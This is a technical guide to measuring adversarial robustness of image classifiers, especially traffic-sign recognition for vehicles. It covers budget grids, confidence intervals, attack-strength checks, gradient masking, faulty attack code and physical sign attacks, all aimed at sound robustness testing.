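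| Birds, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 73.72% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | PGD | 34.63% | 27.79% | 22.19% | 13.37% | 4.59% |

At a budget of one level (1/255), the ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies more than half of the images it had classified correctly, and by 4/255 it misclassifies nearly all of them. A log-normal curve fits this fall in accuracy fairly well. Fitting the curve to the accuracies at 1/255 and 2/255 gives a median critical budget of about 0.9 levels and a log-spread of 0.54, which predict an accuracy of 0.27% at 4/255. The measured accuracy is 0.04%, so fewer images have critical budgets above 4/255 than the curve predicts.

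The bird classifier's accuracy falls even faster. At 1/255, AutoAttack succeeds on 99.8% of the photographs that the network initially gets right, so almost all its critical budgets are below one level. The linear example would predict a drop of this kind, since the bird photographs have 49 times as many values as the CIFAR images. But the network also has to distinguish 200 species instead of ten broad categories, and the number of classes probably matters. With the same architecture and image size, 43% of the initially correct answers remain correct at 1/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 20% do on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The experiments therefore do not separate the effect of resolution from that of task difficulty.

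Networks trained on PGD images lose accuracy gradually. If accuracy falls linearly between the measured points, the CIFAR-10 version loses half its correct answers at about 6.3/255, compared with 0.9/255 for the ordinary network. However, its accuracy on unattacked images is 17 percentage points lower. The PGD-trained network is already more accurate at 1/255, so the two accuracy curves must cross below that budget, at about 0.4/255 by linear interpolation. A vehicle manufacturer choosing between the two would need measurements between 0 and 1/255, especially since nearly all the images a car encounters are unattacked.

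Bosman and colleagues provide a few comparable figures for GTSRB. They used PGD, so their results may overstate accuracy compared with AutoAttack.

| GTSRB network | Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional layers | Ordinary | 95.7% | 21.7% | 5.3% |
| Three convolutional layers | PGD | 72.4% | 55.1% | 39.8% |
| Four convolutional layers | Ordinary | 92.7% | 26.6% | 12.9% |
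| Four convolutional layers | PGD | 79.3% | 63.7% | 45.8% |

Both ordinary sign classifiers lose most of their accuracy by 4/255, so the steepest part of the curve probably lies at untested budgets. For the network with three convolutional layers, a log-normal curve through the two points measured under attack has a median of about 2.2/255 and implies that the network would misclassify 17% of the signs it initially classified correctly at a budget of 1/255. A two-parameter curve can always fit two points, so the 17% figure is only a guess.

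### When the order of two models depends on the budget

Two curves can also cross in the middle of the range. Redgrave and Czajka proposed a training method that does not perturb the parts of each image most important for its label. On CIFAR-10, their larger network trained this way had 81.26% accuracy at 1/255, compared with 80.07% for standard PGD training. At 8/255 the new method had the lower accuracy, 36.50% against 45.52%, so a test at only one of these budgets would have missed the change in ranking.

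Bosman and colleagues found a similar reversal between two ordinary MNIST networks. At ε = 0.012 (about 3 levels), the first network was robust on 100% of the training images it initially classified correctly, and the second on 93%. At ε = 0.04 (about 10 levels), these figures were 49% for the first and 66% for the second. The first network has few very fragile images, but the second has a higher typical critical budget.

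A crossing between two curves matters only if it occurs at budgets that suit the purpose of the test. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compared a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with one trained by TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The TRADES network was more accurate at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15, and they argue from this that researchers should publish whole curves. But 0.15 is about 38 levels, well above the 27 levels at which two CIFAR-10 images from different classes can become identical. The reversal is therefore a poor reason to prefer the PGD-trained network for practical use.

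### Is the threshold a property of the model or of the grid?

Each image has a single critical budget for a given classifier, norm and preprocessing. These budgets vary across images, so a single "critical threshold" for the classifier needs a definition. It could be the budget at which half the initially correct images are misclassified, the budget at which accuracy falls fastest, or the first budget at which accuracy drops below a required level. These can differ widely for the same classifier.

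Even when the threshold is defined, its estimate depends on the grid of budgets that the tester measures. Suppose the threshold is the budget at which the network loses half its correct answers, and the tester draws straight lines between the measured points. The table shows the estimate for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network if the tester leaves out Redgrave and Czajka's smaller budgets.

| Smallest nonzero budget measured | Estimated threshold |
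|---|---|
| 8/255 | 4.0/255 |
| 4/255 | 2.0/255 |
| 2/255 | 1.1/255 |
| 1/255 | 0.9/255 |

The model and the attack are the same in every row. With the two coarsest grids, the estimate is half the first nonzero budget, because accuracy there is already close to zero. With the finer grids, the estimate begins to settle. A threshold describes the model under that attack if it hardly moves when the tester adds nearby budgets. Otherwise, it mostly reflects the grid. By this standard, the bird classifier's threshold is unknown, since the measurements show only that it lies below 1/255. The LISA results of Tadessa and colleagues have the same weakness, because their first PGD budget is already 0.05.

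Some sharp drops in accuracy come from the model. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network fell abruptly just beyond its training budget of 0.3, presumably because it was never trained on larger changes. To confirm such a drop, a tester needs to measure accuracy at several budgets on each side of it.

A threshold may also depend more on the particular trained copy of a network than on its design. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports very large differences in certified robustness between networks trained from different random seeds. Certified robustness requires a proof that no change within ε alters the label. Accuracy under attack can be steadier. Over Redgrave and Czajka's five runs, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 1/255 varied by only about 0.4 percentage points around its mean. However, one of their TRADES networks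 for birds varied by 3 points at 2/255. A manufacturer that retrains a classifier should measure the curve again.

Classifiers with similar overall curves can also differ in which images are easiest to attack. Bosman and colleagues compared how 12 MNIST networks ranked the same test images by critical budget. The average correlation between two networks was 0.39, where 1 would mean an identical order. A sign that is easy to attack on one classifier may therefore be fairly safe on another, so a tester should not reuse a list of "fragile signs" from an earlier model.

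### Choosing the budgets to measure

The following procedure produces a grid that covers the whole fall in accuracy without an attack at every level.

1. Measure clean accuracy, then start below one level, for example at 0.25/255 and 0.5/255.
2. Double the budget each time: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64/255.
3. Wherever accuracy drops by more than about 10 percentage points between neighbouring budgets, add one between them.
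4. Continue upwards until the attack succeeds on every image.
5. Give a confidence interval for each point.

If the vehicle's software rounds images to whole levels after an attacker could have changed them, the tester should report budgets below one level separately. Testing at these budgets is still useful for a high-resolution classifier whose accuracy has already collapsed at 1/255, because it shows whether the classifier's critical budgets are just below one level or far below it.

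Doubling the budget at each step works well because critical budgets tend to differ by ratios rather than fixed amounts. An ordinary classifier may lose half its accuracy between 1/255 and 2/255, but the change in accuracy between 31/255 and 32/255 is usually negligible. For the same reason, plotting ε on a logarithmic scale makes the fall in accuracy easier to see. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so clean accuracy needs a separate mark at the left.

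In the third step, the tester could add a budget of 1.4/255 between 1/255 and 2/255, or 3/255 between 2/255 and 4/255. If the software rounds images to whole pixel levels, there is no level between 1/255 and 2/255, so the curve has a real step there. The 10-point rule is a convenience, and a tester who cares about a particular pass mark should add budgets around the point where accuracy crosses it.

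Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack reaches 100% success, since an attack with no limit should always be able to cause an error. Redgrave and Czajka's range reaches that point for ordinary networks but not for adversarially trained ones, which still have up to 45.52% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The upper part of the curve is mainly useful for checking that the attack works. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2, or 51 levels, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so accuracy there has little practical meaning. A vertical line on the graph should mark the largest budget at which people can still read the signs.

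They also warn that if attack success falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed. One of Redgrave and Czajka's bird classifiers has 0.00% accuracy at 2/255 and 0.01% at 4/255. An ideal attack could not produce this rise, but the difference is only a few images over five runs. A tester can prevent such reversals by keeping every perturbed image that fools the classifier and counting it as a success at all larger budgets.

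### Searching image by image

A tester can search for each image's critical budget directly instead of using the same grid for every image. Carlini et al. and Dong et al. both suggest a binary search for attacks such as PGD, which look for an error within a fixed budget. To find the first whole level from 1 to 64 at which the attack succeeds, the tester starts at 32, then tries 16 or 48, and so on. Six attacks per image are enough if the attack succeeds at 64/255, and sorting the results gives the whole curve in steps of one level. However, an attack may miss an error at 32/255, and the search then never tries smaller budgets. Repeating the attack at a few fixed budgets would reveal such misses.

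In a 2024 study, Siedel and colleagues instead took small gradient steps outwards from the image and stopped as soon as the label changed. With large steps, the measured distances clustered at a few values and were too high, because a label change between two steps was recorded only at the later one. They settled on steps of 0.0003, less than a tenth of a level. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance was 0.0052, or 1.3 levels, for an ordinary network and 0.0102, or 2.6 levels, for one trained with random noise and other image changes.

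They found that the PGD and AutoAttack versions in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox continue after the label changes and use the full budget, so the size of their perturbations is a poor guide to the critical budget. If PGD succeeds at 8/255 with a perturbation of 8 levels, the same image might also be misclassified at 1/255.

### Confidence intervals

If a classifier gets 570 of 1,000 attacked images right, its robust accuracy is 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 60%. The usual formula for an accuracy p measured on n images, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when p is close to 0 or 1. If the attack succeeds on all 1,000 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although the true robust accuracy could be as high as about 0.3%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, works better at the ends of the curve.

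These formulas assume that the images are independent, which is not true of GTSRB. Its 12,630 test images show only 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each. At an accuracy of 57%, treating every image as independent gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. If the classifier always got all 30 images of a sign right or all 30 wrong, the margin would be 4.7 points. The true figure probably lies between the two. A tester can estimate it by repeatedly drawing 421 signs at random, with replacement, and calculating the accuracy on all their images each time. Using the same draws at every budget gives a band around the whole curve.

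This band reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Redgrave and Czajka trained each network five times, and their plus-or-minus figures measure how much the result varies between training runs. A report on a single finished classifier needs an interval for the choice of test images, while a report that recommends a training method needs intervals for both sources of variation.

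For a safety requirement, a confidence interval for the budget may be more useful than one for the accuracy. Kielhöfer estimates the budget below which 5% of initially correct images fail. He sorts the critical budgets from smallest to largest and uses the binomial distribution to find which ranks are likely to enclose the true 5% point. With 1,000 images, these are roughly the 37th and 65th. For one MNIST network, the interval was 0.009 to 0.017, or about 2.3 to 4.3 levels.

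This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it needs many images. With only about 100 images, the interval for another network ran from 0.005 to 0.033, too wide to tell whether 95% of its correct answers would stay correct at 2/255 or at 8/255. Kielhöfer used budgets from a verifier, which took more than 4,000 hours of computing for the first network. Using an attack instead takes much less computing but gives only an upper estimate of the budget that 95% of the images withstand.

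## Checking that the attack is strong enough

Misclassification may stay low as ε increases because the classifier is robust or because the attack is weak. A plot of misclassification against ε alone cannot show which is true, so the tester also needs evidence about the attack's strength.

### What attacks and proofs establish

An attack can miss perturbations that cause errors, so the misclassification rate it measures is a lower bound on the true rate at that budget. The share of images that a verifier cannot prove robust at the same budget is an upper bound, because the classifier cannot fail on the images that were proved robust.

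Suppose a classifier misclassifies 430 of 1,000 test images under attack at 8/255, and a verifier proves 500 of the remaining 570 robust. That leaves 70 images unresolved, so the true error rate at this budget is between 43% and 50%. A stronger attack might raise the lower bound, and more computing time for the verifier might reduce the upper bound.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where proofs are possible, but a proof covers only the images it was run on, not new ones a vehicle will encounter. Proofs also take so much computing time that most testers will have no useful upper bound on the error rate, and will have to judge from the attack itself how far its lower bound is below the true rate.

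### Why a single step can miss

FGSM tests only one altered version of each image, always at the full ε. It can miss an error because the step is too long or the direction is poor.

Suppose a classifier still labels a stop sign "stop" when its pixel values move up to 3 levels in FGSM's direction, labels it "yield" between 3 and 6 levels, and labels it "stop" again beyond 6. FGSM finds the error at ε = 4/255. At ε = 8/255, it moves the pixel values past the error region, so the test counts the sign as robust even though the larger budget still allows a change of 4 levels. PGD with steps of 1 level would enter the region on its fourth step and would tend to stay there because the loss is high.

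Overshooting of this kind happens in networks trained on FGSM images. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way at 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the training data, its accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose while its accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed. They found that a new error region had formed along the FGSM direction, so that short steps fooled the network more often than the full step did. A tester who used only FGSM would have wrongly concluded that the network had become more robust.

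A partial remedy is to look for the smallest fraction of the FGSM step that causes an error, as does a training method from other researchers that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe. At 8/255, a tester can check the image at each whole level from 1 to 8, which takes only one gradient calculation and eight runs of the classifier.

Shorter steps do not help if the direction is wrong, which can happen where the loss curves sharply. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in networks trained with one-step attacks, some image changes meant to raise the loss lower it instead.

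### The flat FGSM curve on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported that FGSM's error rate on ImageNet was about 63% to 69% for every budget from 2 to 32 levels. In an earlier study, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), they ran FGSM on all 50,000 validation images. Accuracy halved at the smallest budgets, stayed roughly constant up to 32, and then fell to almost zero at 128. They suggested that the final drop occurred because noise of that size makes the image unrecognizable, even to people.

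Other attacks on the same kind of network show that the flat stretch does not mean that about a third of the images withstand every change of up to 32 levels. The table gives misclassification rates for ordinary Inception-v3 networks, which got about 22% of unaltered images wrong. The least likely class is the label the network gives the lowest probability for the original image.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
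|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 69.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated FGSM steps of 1 level | 68.6% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 76.7% | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

By a budget of 8/255, the networks correctly classified fewer than 2% of the images under the last attack. The plateau was therefore an artifact of FGSM, and the networks had almost no robustness at budgets where they still classified a third of the images correctly under FGSM.

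The top row also shows directly that the one-step attack missed errors. Misclassification falls by 2.3 percentage points between 8/255 and 16/255, so for at least 1,150 of the 50,000 images, the attack succeeded at 8/255 but failed at 16/255.

Repeating the FGSM step helped surprisingly little in this experiment. Kurakin and colleagues used about 10 steps at 8/255 and 20 at 16/255, but the attack still got no further than 74%. Targeting a specific wrong label made much more difference than adding steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both targeted and untargeted attacks. A targeted attack sometimes finds errors that an untargeted one misses, even though the untargeted attack should in theory be easier.

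*Adversarial Attacks on Faster R-CNN Model for Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared FGSM and PGD on ApolloScape, a set of high-resolution images of real road scenes. Both attacks targeted a detector, which must locate objects as well as name them. PGD severely reduced its accuracy and led to more false detections, while FGSM did more limited damage but still hurt performance in critical categories. Detection scores do not convert to misclassification rates, so the study supports only the ranking of the two attacks. Gao and colleagues found the same ranking on road signs, where FGSM barely hurt a classifier and PGD roughly halved its accuracy.

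### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD both depend on the gradient pointing towards nearby errors. When it does not, researchers call the problem gradient masking. The errors still exist, and an attacker who uses a different loss or no gradient can find them.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several causes of gradient masking. A processing step such as rounding may have no useful derivative, or numerical errors may corrupt the gradient. The classifier may behave randomly, so the gradient changes between runs. The gradient may also be too small or too large to use. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found a remarkable degree of masking even in fully differentiable models.

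It can occur even in an ordinary network with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one filled bubble, a network gave a score of 49.2 to "mark" and −48.6 to "no mark". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of "no mark" should have been about 10⁻⁴³, but the computer's 32-bit arithmetic returned 0, and the probability of "mark" became exactly 1.

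The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores equals the probabilities minus the correct answer, which here is (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation therefore gives every pixel a gradient of zero. Since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the image unchanged, and the tester records a success for the classifier. In one network, all 1,000 test images had a zero gradient at the first step.

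The fix was to replace the loss with the difference between the highest wrong score and the correct score. This margin loss skips the softmax, so a confident prediction no longer makes the gradient vanish. The table shows the robust accuracy of two copies of the same network under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. One copy learned only from clear marks, and the other also learned from ambiguous ones.

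| Training images and attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks, margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous marks too, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Ambiguous marks too, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

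With cross-entropy, the second network appeared to withstand 64.7% of attacks at 16/255, when in fact it withstood none even at 4/255.

The same mechanism may explain why repeated FGSM steps stalled on ImageNet. When a network gives the correct label a probability near 1, the cross-entropy gradient for that label almost vanishes. The gradient towards the least likely class stays large because the network gives that class a probability near 0. Kurakin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

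Sign classifiers are also highly accurate and often very confident. A gradient of exactly zero is probably rarer with 43 classes than with two, since the probabilities of all 42 wrong labels have to round to zero, but a tester can easily count the images where every gradient entry is zero. Smaller numerical errors also matter. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes earlier work that traced part of the general overestimation of robustness to floating-point errors in the gradient.

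Another way to look for masking is to plot the loss around a few images. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for a defence that applies random processing to each image. The loss surface was extremely spiky, with many dips where a gradient search could get stuck. Holding the random choices constant made it much smoother, though a significant dip remained.

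### Label leaking

FGSM can also produce images that are easier to classify than the originals. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images and then tested it with FGSM. The network classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but 88.7% of images attacked at 8/255.

They call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. The pattern is simple and predictable, so a network that sees many examples in training can learn to identify the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not. A second network, which they trained and tested with single steps towards the least likely class, did not show this effect, and its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 73.4% at 8/255.

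The effect also vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. Kurakin and colleagues advise against measuring robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label. For testers who do use FGSM, they suggest computing the gradient with the label the network predicts.

Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a clear warning of label leaking, but leaking can occur without it. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the handwritten-digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images. They found that 79 of 10,000 labels leaked at ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than it prevented.

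Removing the leak does not make a one-step test reliable. A network trained on one-step attacks towards the least likely class kept 73.9% accuracy against that attack at 16/255. Against repeated steps towards the same class, a network trained this way had 1.5% accuracy, hardly better than the 0.7% of an ordinarily trained network. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing any network only with the attack used to train it. A supplier who reports FGSM results for a sign classifier should therefore say which attack, if any, was used in training.

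### Sanity tests

Carlini and colleagues propose several tests that a sound attack should pass. The table gives the most useful ones, with what a failure indicates.

| What should happen | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|
| Many steps succeed at least as often as one step | An error in the many-step attack, often too large a step, or a masked gradient |
| Success never falls as ε grows | The attack misses errors that it could reach, through overshooting, masking or a coding error |
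| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | If success rises, the attack had not finished, and the reported misclassification rate is too low |
| Very large budgets reach total failure | The tester is applying the attack incorrectly, or the gradient is useless |
| Attacks that use the gradient beat those that do not | Gradient masking |

When an iterative attack does worse than a single-step attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the attack's objective after each step for one image. The objective should improve at almost every step. If it fluctuates, a smaller step size may help.

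An attack has run long enough when doubling the number of steps no longer makes it more successful. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally reach this point within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million. The 7 or 10 steps common in published studies may be enough for an undefended classifier whose accuracy is already near zero, but the tester has to check by doubling them. Carlini and colleagues also point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They recommend at least 10 random starting points, because a search that gets stuck from one may succeed from another.

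In the large-budget test, accuracy should be no better than chance when the budget is 128/255, because the attack can then turn every image the same grey. At 255/255 accuracy should be zero, since the attack can replace a stop sign with a picture of any other sign.

An attack can pass one test and still be too weak. Under a cross-entropy attack, the ballot network trained only on clear marks scored 100% at every budget. The attack's success rate never fell as ε grew, and doubling the steps would probably have changed nothing, since a zero gradient doesn't move the image at any step. Only the large-budget test exposed the fault. FGSM on ImageNet passed that test, with accuracy falling to almost zero at 128 levels, but it failed on about a third of the images at moderate budgets. A comparison with an attack that takes repeated steps would have revealed this.

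To test for masking, the tester needs at least one attack that doesn't use the classifier's gradient. The Boundary Attack uses only the label that the classifier returns, so a saturated loss doesn't affect it, but it needs many more queries. Even random search can help, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. The tester can also create attacked images using a similar, undefended classifier and try them on the one under test.

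The tester should combine the results image by image, counting an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose PGD fools a sign classifier on 400 of 1,000 images, and a gradient-free attack fools it on 250, including 30 that PGD missed. The classifier has failed on 430 images, so its failure rate under attack is at least 43%. The tester should also examine the 30 extra images, because PGD is a white-box attack and should have succeeded on them too.

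Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient and warn against following it mechanically. A classifier with an unusual defence may pass every test in the table and still fail against an attack designed for that defence.

### Faults in attack software

Testers usually take their attacks from a software library, and versions of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà et al.) describes three recurring problems with robustness tests: researchers choose different models and success measures, library developers rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and some attacks get far more computing time than others.

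Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) built the *AttackBench* benchmark to test the attacks themselves. They ran 102 implementations against nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 passes through the network for each image. They scored each implementation by comparing its curve of accuracy against ε with the best curve from all the attacks combined. A score of 100% means that the attack always found the smallest known perturbation, and no implementation averaged 100% across the networks.

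*Evaluating the Evaluators* reports that APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library but only 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixel values. Part of this gap comes from the benchmark's limit on passes. The Toolbox version restarted the search five times instead of once, so it reached the limit before it could try smaller budgets. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the gap was smaller but still large, at 97.5% for the original code and 77.5% for the Toolbox.

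The choice of loss may matter even more. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used a loss based on the difference between class scores, much like the one that overcame masking in the ballot networks. Along with the attack's name, such as "APGD" or "PGD", a report should therefore give the library and its version, the loss, the step size, and the numbers of steps and restarts, because these can change the result.

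Some faults in attack code crash the program, which a tester will notice, but others silently weaken the attack. Many implementations return the last image they tried instead of the best, so they can discard an image that the classifier had already misclassified. With no limit on ε, every attack should eventually succeed on every image, but one ℓ∞ attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 42.9% of images.

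A coding error can also make the classifier look worse than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes such an error in the attack on the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each with a budget of 8/255, but every round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after 20. The attack's designers acknowledged the mistake.

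If an attack exceeds the budget, the errors it finds outside the budget do not count, so its misclassification rate is no longer a lower bound. When Fort enforced the budget, he measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with almost none under the faulty attack. However, he had helped design the defence and tested a stronger version of it, so the difference is not due only to the fault in the attack. Subtracting each original image from its attacked version would have immediately shown that the changes exceeded the budget.

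Even a correct, standard set of attacks becomes outdated. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, ranks the belief that passing a fixed set of attacks shows a model is safe as the most consequential untested assumption in the studies it covers. Its reason is that new attacks routinely defeat models that passed earlier sets. A manufacturer should date its result and repeat the test when a stronger attack appears.

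### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM remains useful because it is fast and the misclassifications it finds are real. In the CIFAR-10 runs of *AttackBench*, it took 7.9 seconds and scored 62.9%, while the two best ℓ∞ attacks took 626 to 712 seconds and scored about 97.5%. A tester can run FGSM over a dozen budgets to see roughly where accuracy starts to fall, then use stronger attacks around and below that point, since the fall probably starts at a smaller budget than FGSM indicates.

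FGSM can also settle some questions without a further attack. Suppose a manufacturer allows at most 10% misclassification at a budget of 4/255, and FGSM already causes 35%. A stronger attack could only raise that figure, so the budget is too large for this classifier, provided people can still read the attacked signs. If FGSM had caused only 5%, the manufacturer would have learned very little, because a stronger attack might still push the figure above 10%.

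FGSM also suits regression testing, where engineers repeat a test after every software change to catch unintended effects. Without a random start, FGSM should give nearly the same result each time, so a sudden shift suggests that the weights, resizing or pixel scale has changed. Engineers should investigate a rise in accuracy as carefully as a fall, since label leaking and overfitting to FGSM both raise accuracy.

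One-step attacks can fool a network they weren't computed on more often than repeated attacks can. Kurakin and colleagues took attacked images at 16/255 that fooled one Inception-v3 network and tested them on a second that differed only in its random initial weights and the order of its training images. Images from FGSM, a one-step attack, fooled the second network 56% of the time. The rate was 46% for repeated FGSM steps and 13% for repeated steps towards the least likely class. A manufacturer that buys a sealed vision unit could therefore include FGSM images computed on its own substitute classifier in a black-box test.

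## From a misclassified image to what the vehicle does

A misclassification rate describes separate images, but a vehicle acts on a stream of them. At 50 km/h, a car with a camera running at 30 frames per second moves about 46 cm between frames, so misreading a stop sign in one frame may make no difference to where it stops. The outcome depends on every stage that processes the frame, from the camera to the wheels, and the table shows what happens to an altered frame at each one.

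| Stage | What can weaken the error | What can amplify it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, angle, blur and lighting distort a pattern placed in the scene | An attacker can design the pattern to work from many viewpoints |
| Image processing | Resizing, rounding and compression remove part of a perturbation | Enlarging a small sign gives an attack on the result more values to change |
| Detector | A slightly shifted crop can misalign the perturbation | The classifier never receives a sign that the detector misses |
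| Classifier | The wrong label may call for the same action as the right one | The wrong label may call for the opposite action |
| Tracking | Correct frames can outvote a few wrong ones | The system may store a false sign after a brief error |
| Planner | Map or GPS rules can overrule an implausible path | A false obstacle can trigger braking that no rule prevents |
| Control | Steering limits and smoothing absorb short errors | Late commands turn a small error into a larger one |

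A digital test applies ε at one point in this chain. If the tester alters the resized crop just before the classifier, the earlier stages cannot weaken the perturbation. Someone who alters the scene needs a pattern that still works after every stage, but doesn't need access to the car's software.

### Printed signs at changing distances

Lu and colleagues tested the camera stage in 2017. They altered photographs of stop signs using FGSM at 51/255 and two stronger attacks, printed the cropped signs on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They computed perturbations for 100 signs against YOLO, a detector that finds and names objects in a single pass, and for another 30 against a separate sign classifier. They ran YOLO on the photographs of all the prints. The table gives the share of photographs in which YOLO detected a stop sign, and the same figure for unaltered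 prints of the same signs. L-BFGS, one of the attacks, is an optimisation method that searches for a small change that causes an error.

| Network targeted | Print | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Detector | FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Detector | Repeated FGSM steps | 29% | 27% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
| Classifier | Unaltered | 67% | 30% |
| Classifier | FGSM | 47% | 7% |
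| Classifier | Repeated FGSM steps | 40% | 20% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% |

At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the prints designed to fool it about as often as the unaltered ones. At 0.5 metres, repeated FGSM steps more than halved its detection rate. But the FGSM prints designed to fool the classifier reduced YOLO's detection rate more at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier attack's coarser patterns, which remain visible from farther away. With 30 signs, though, 7% and 30% represent only about two and nine prints.

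YOLO also missed most of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so the experiment shows that many perturbations added few errors at that distance, not that YOLO recognised the prints reliably. Only YOLO was tested on the prints, so the experiment also does not show how the sign classifier would have labelled them.

Lu and colleagues then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. They argued that a rolling majority vote over the frames would give the control system the right label.

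They designed their attacks for a single digital view of each sign and asked whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints. Later researchers did so by including the viewpoints in the optimisation. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They drove through a location several times, collected the camera frames, and projected a candidate patch into each frame at the correct size and angle. They varied the patch's colours and blurred it, then searched for one pattern that would mislead the driving model across all the frames.

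Distance still matters for printed attacks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches printed along the edges of traffic signs against a GTSRB classifier, and the success rate fell as the camera moved away. The prints were again on A4 paper, much smaller than a real sign, so the distances do not apply directly to a road. Results since 2017 have refuted the general claim that changing distance makes physical attacks harmless, but not the observation that it weakens them.

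### Votes and memory across frames

The same error rate per frame can affect a vehicle's behaviour greatly or hardly at all, depending on how the software combines frames. Suppose a system receives 15 frames of a sign and misreads each with the same probability, independently of the others. It might take a majority vote, or store the first sign it recognises and ignore later frames that disagree.

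| Chance of misreading each frame | Majority of the 15 are wrong | All 15 are wrong | At least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | 79% |
| 30% | 5% | Below 0.01% | 99.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 0.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | Above 99.99% | 21% | Nearly 100% |

A majority vote across frames reduces error rates well below half and increases those well above it. If the vehicle remembers any sign it detects, an attacker must cause an error in every frame to hide a real sign, but may need only one to plant a false sign. Errors in real frames are not independent, because consecutive pictures of a sign look alike and an attacker can aim for the same error in each. If the errors were perfectly correlated, a wrong vote, a hidden sign and a planted sign would each be as likely as an error in one frame.

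Tests of production cars fit this difference between hiding and planting signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tried published attacks on four commercial cars. Of 30 test combinations meant to hide a sign, 28 failed and two worked every time. The paper identifies a likely cause, which it calls spatial memorisation. The recognition system keeps a sign in memory after recognising it, so later misreadings don't remove it. The paper also gives formulas that convert success on individual frames into success against the whole system.

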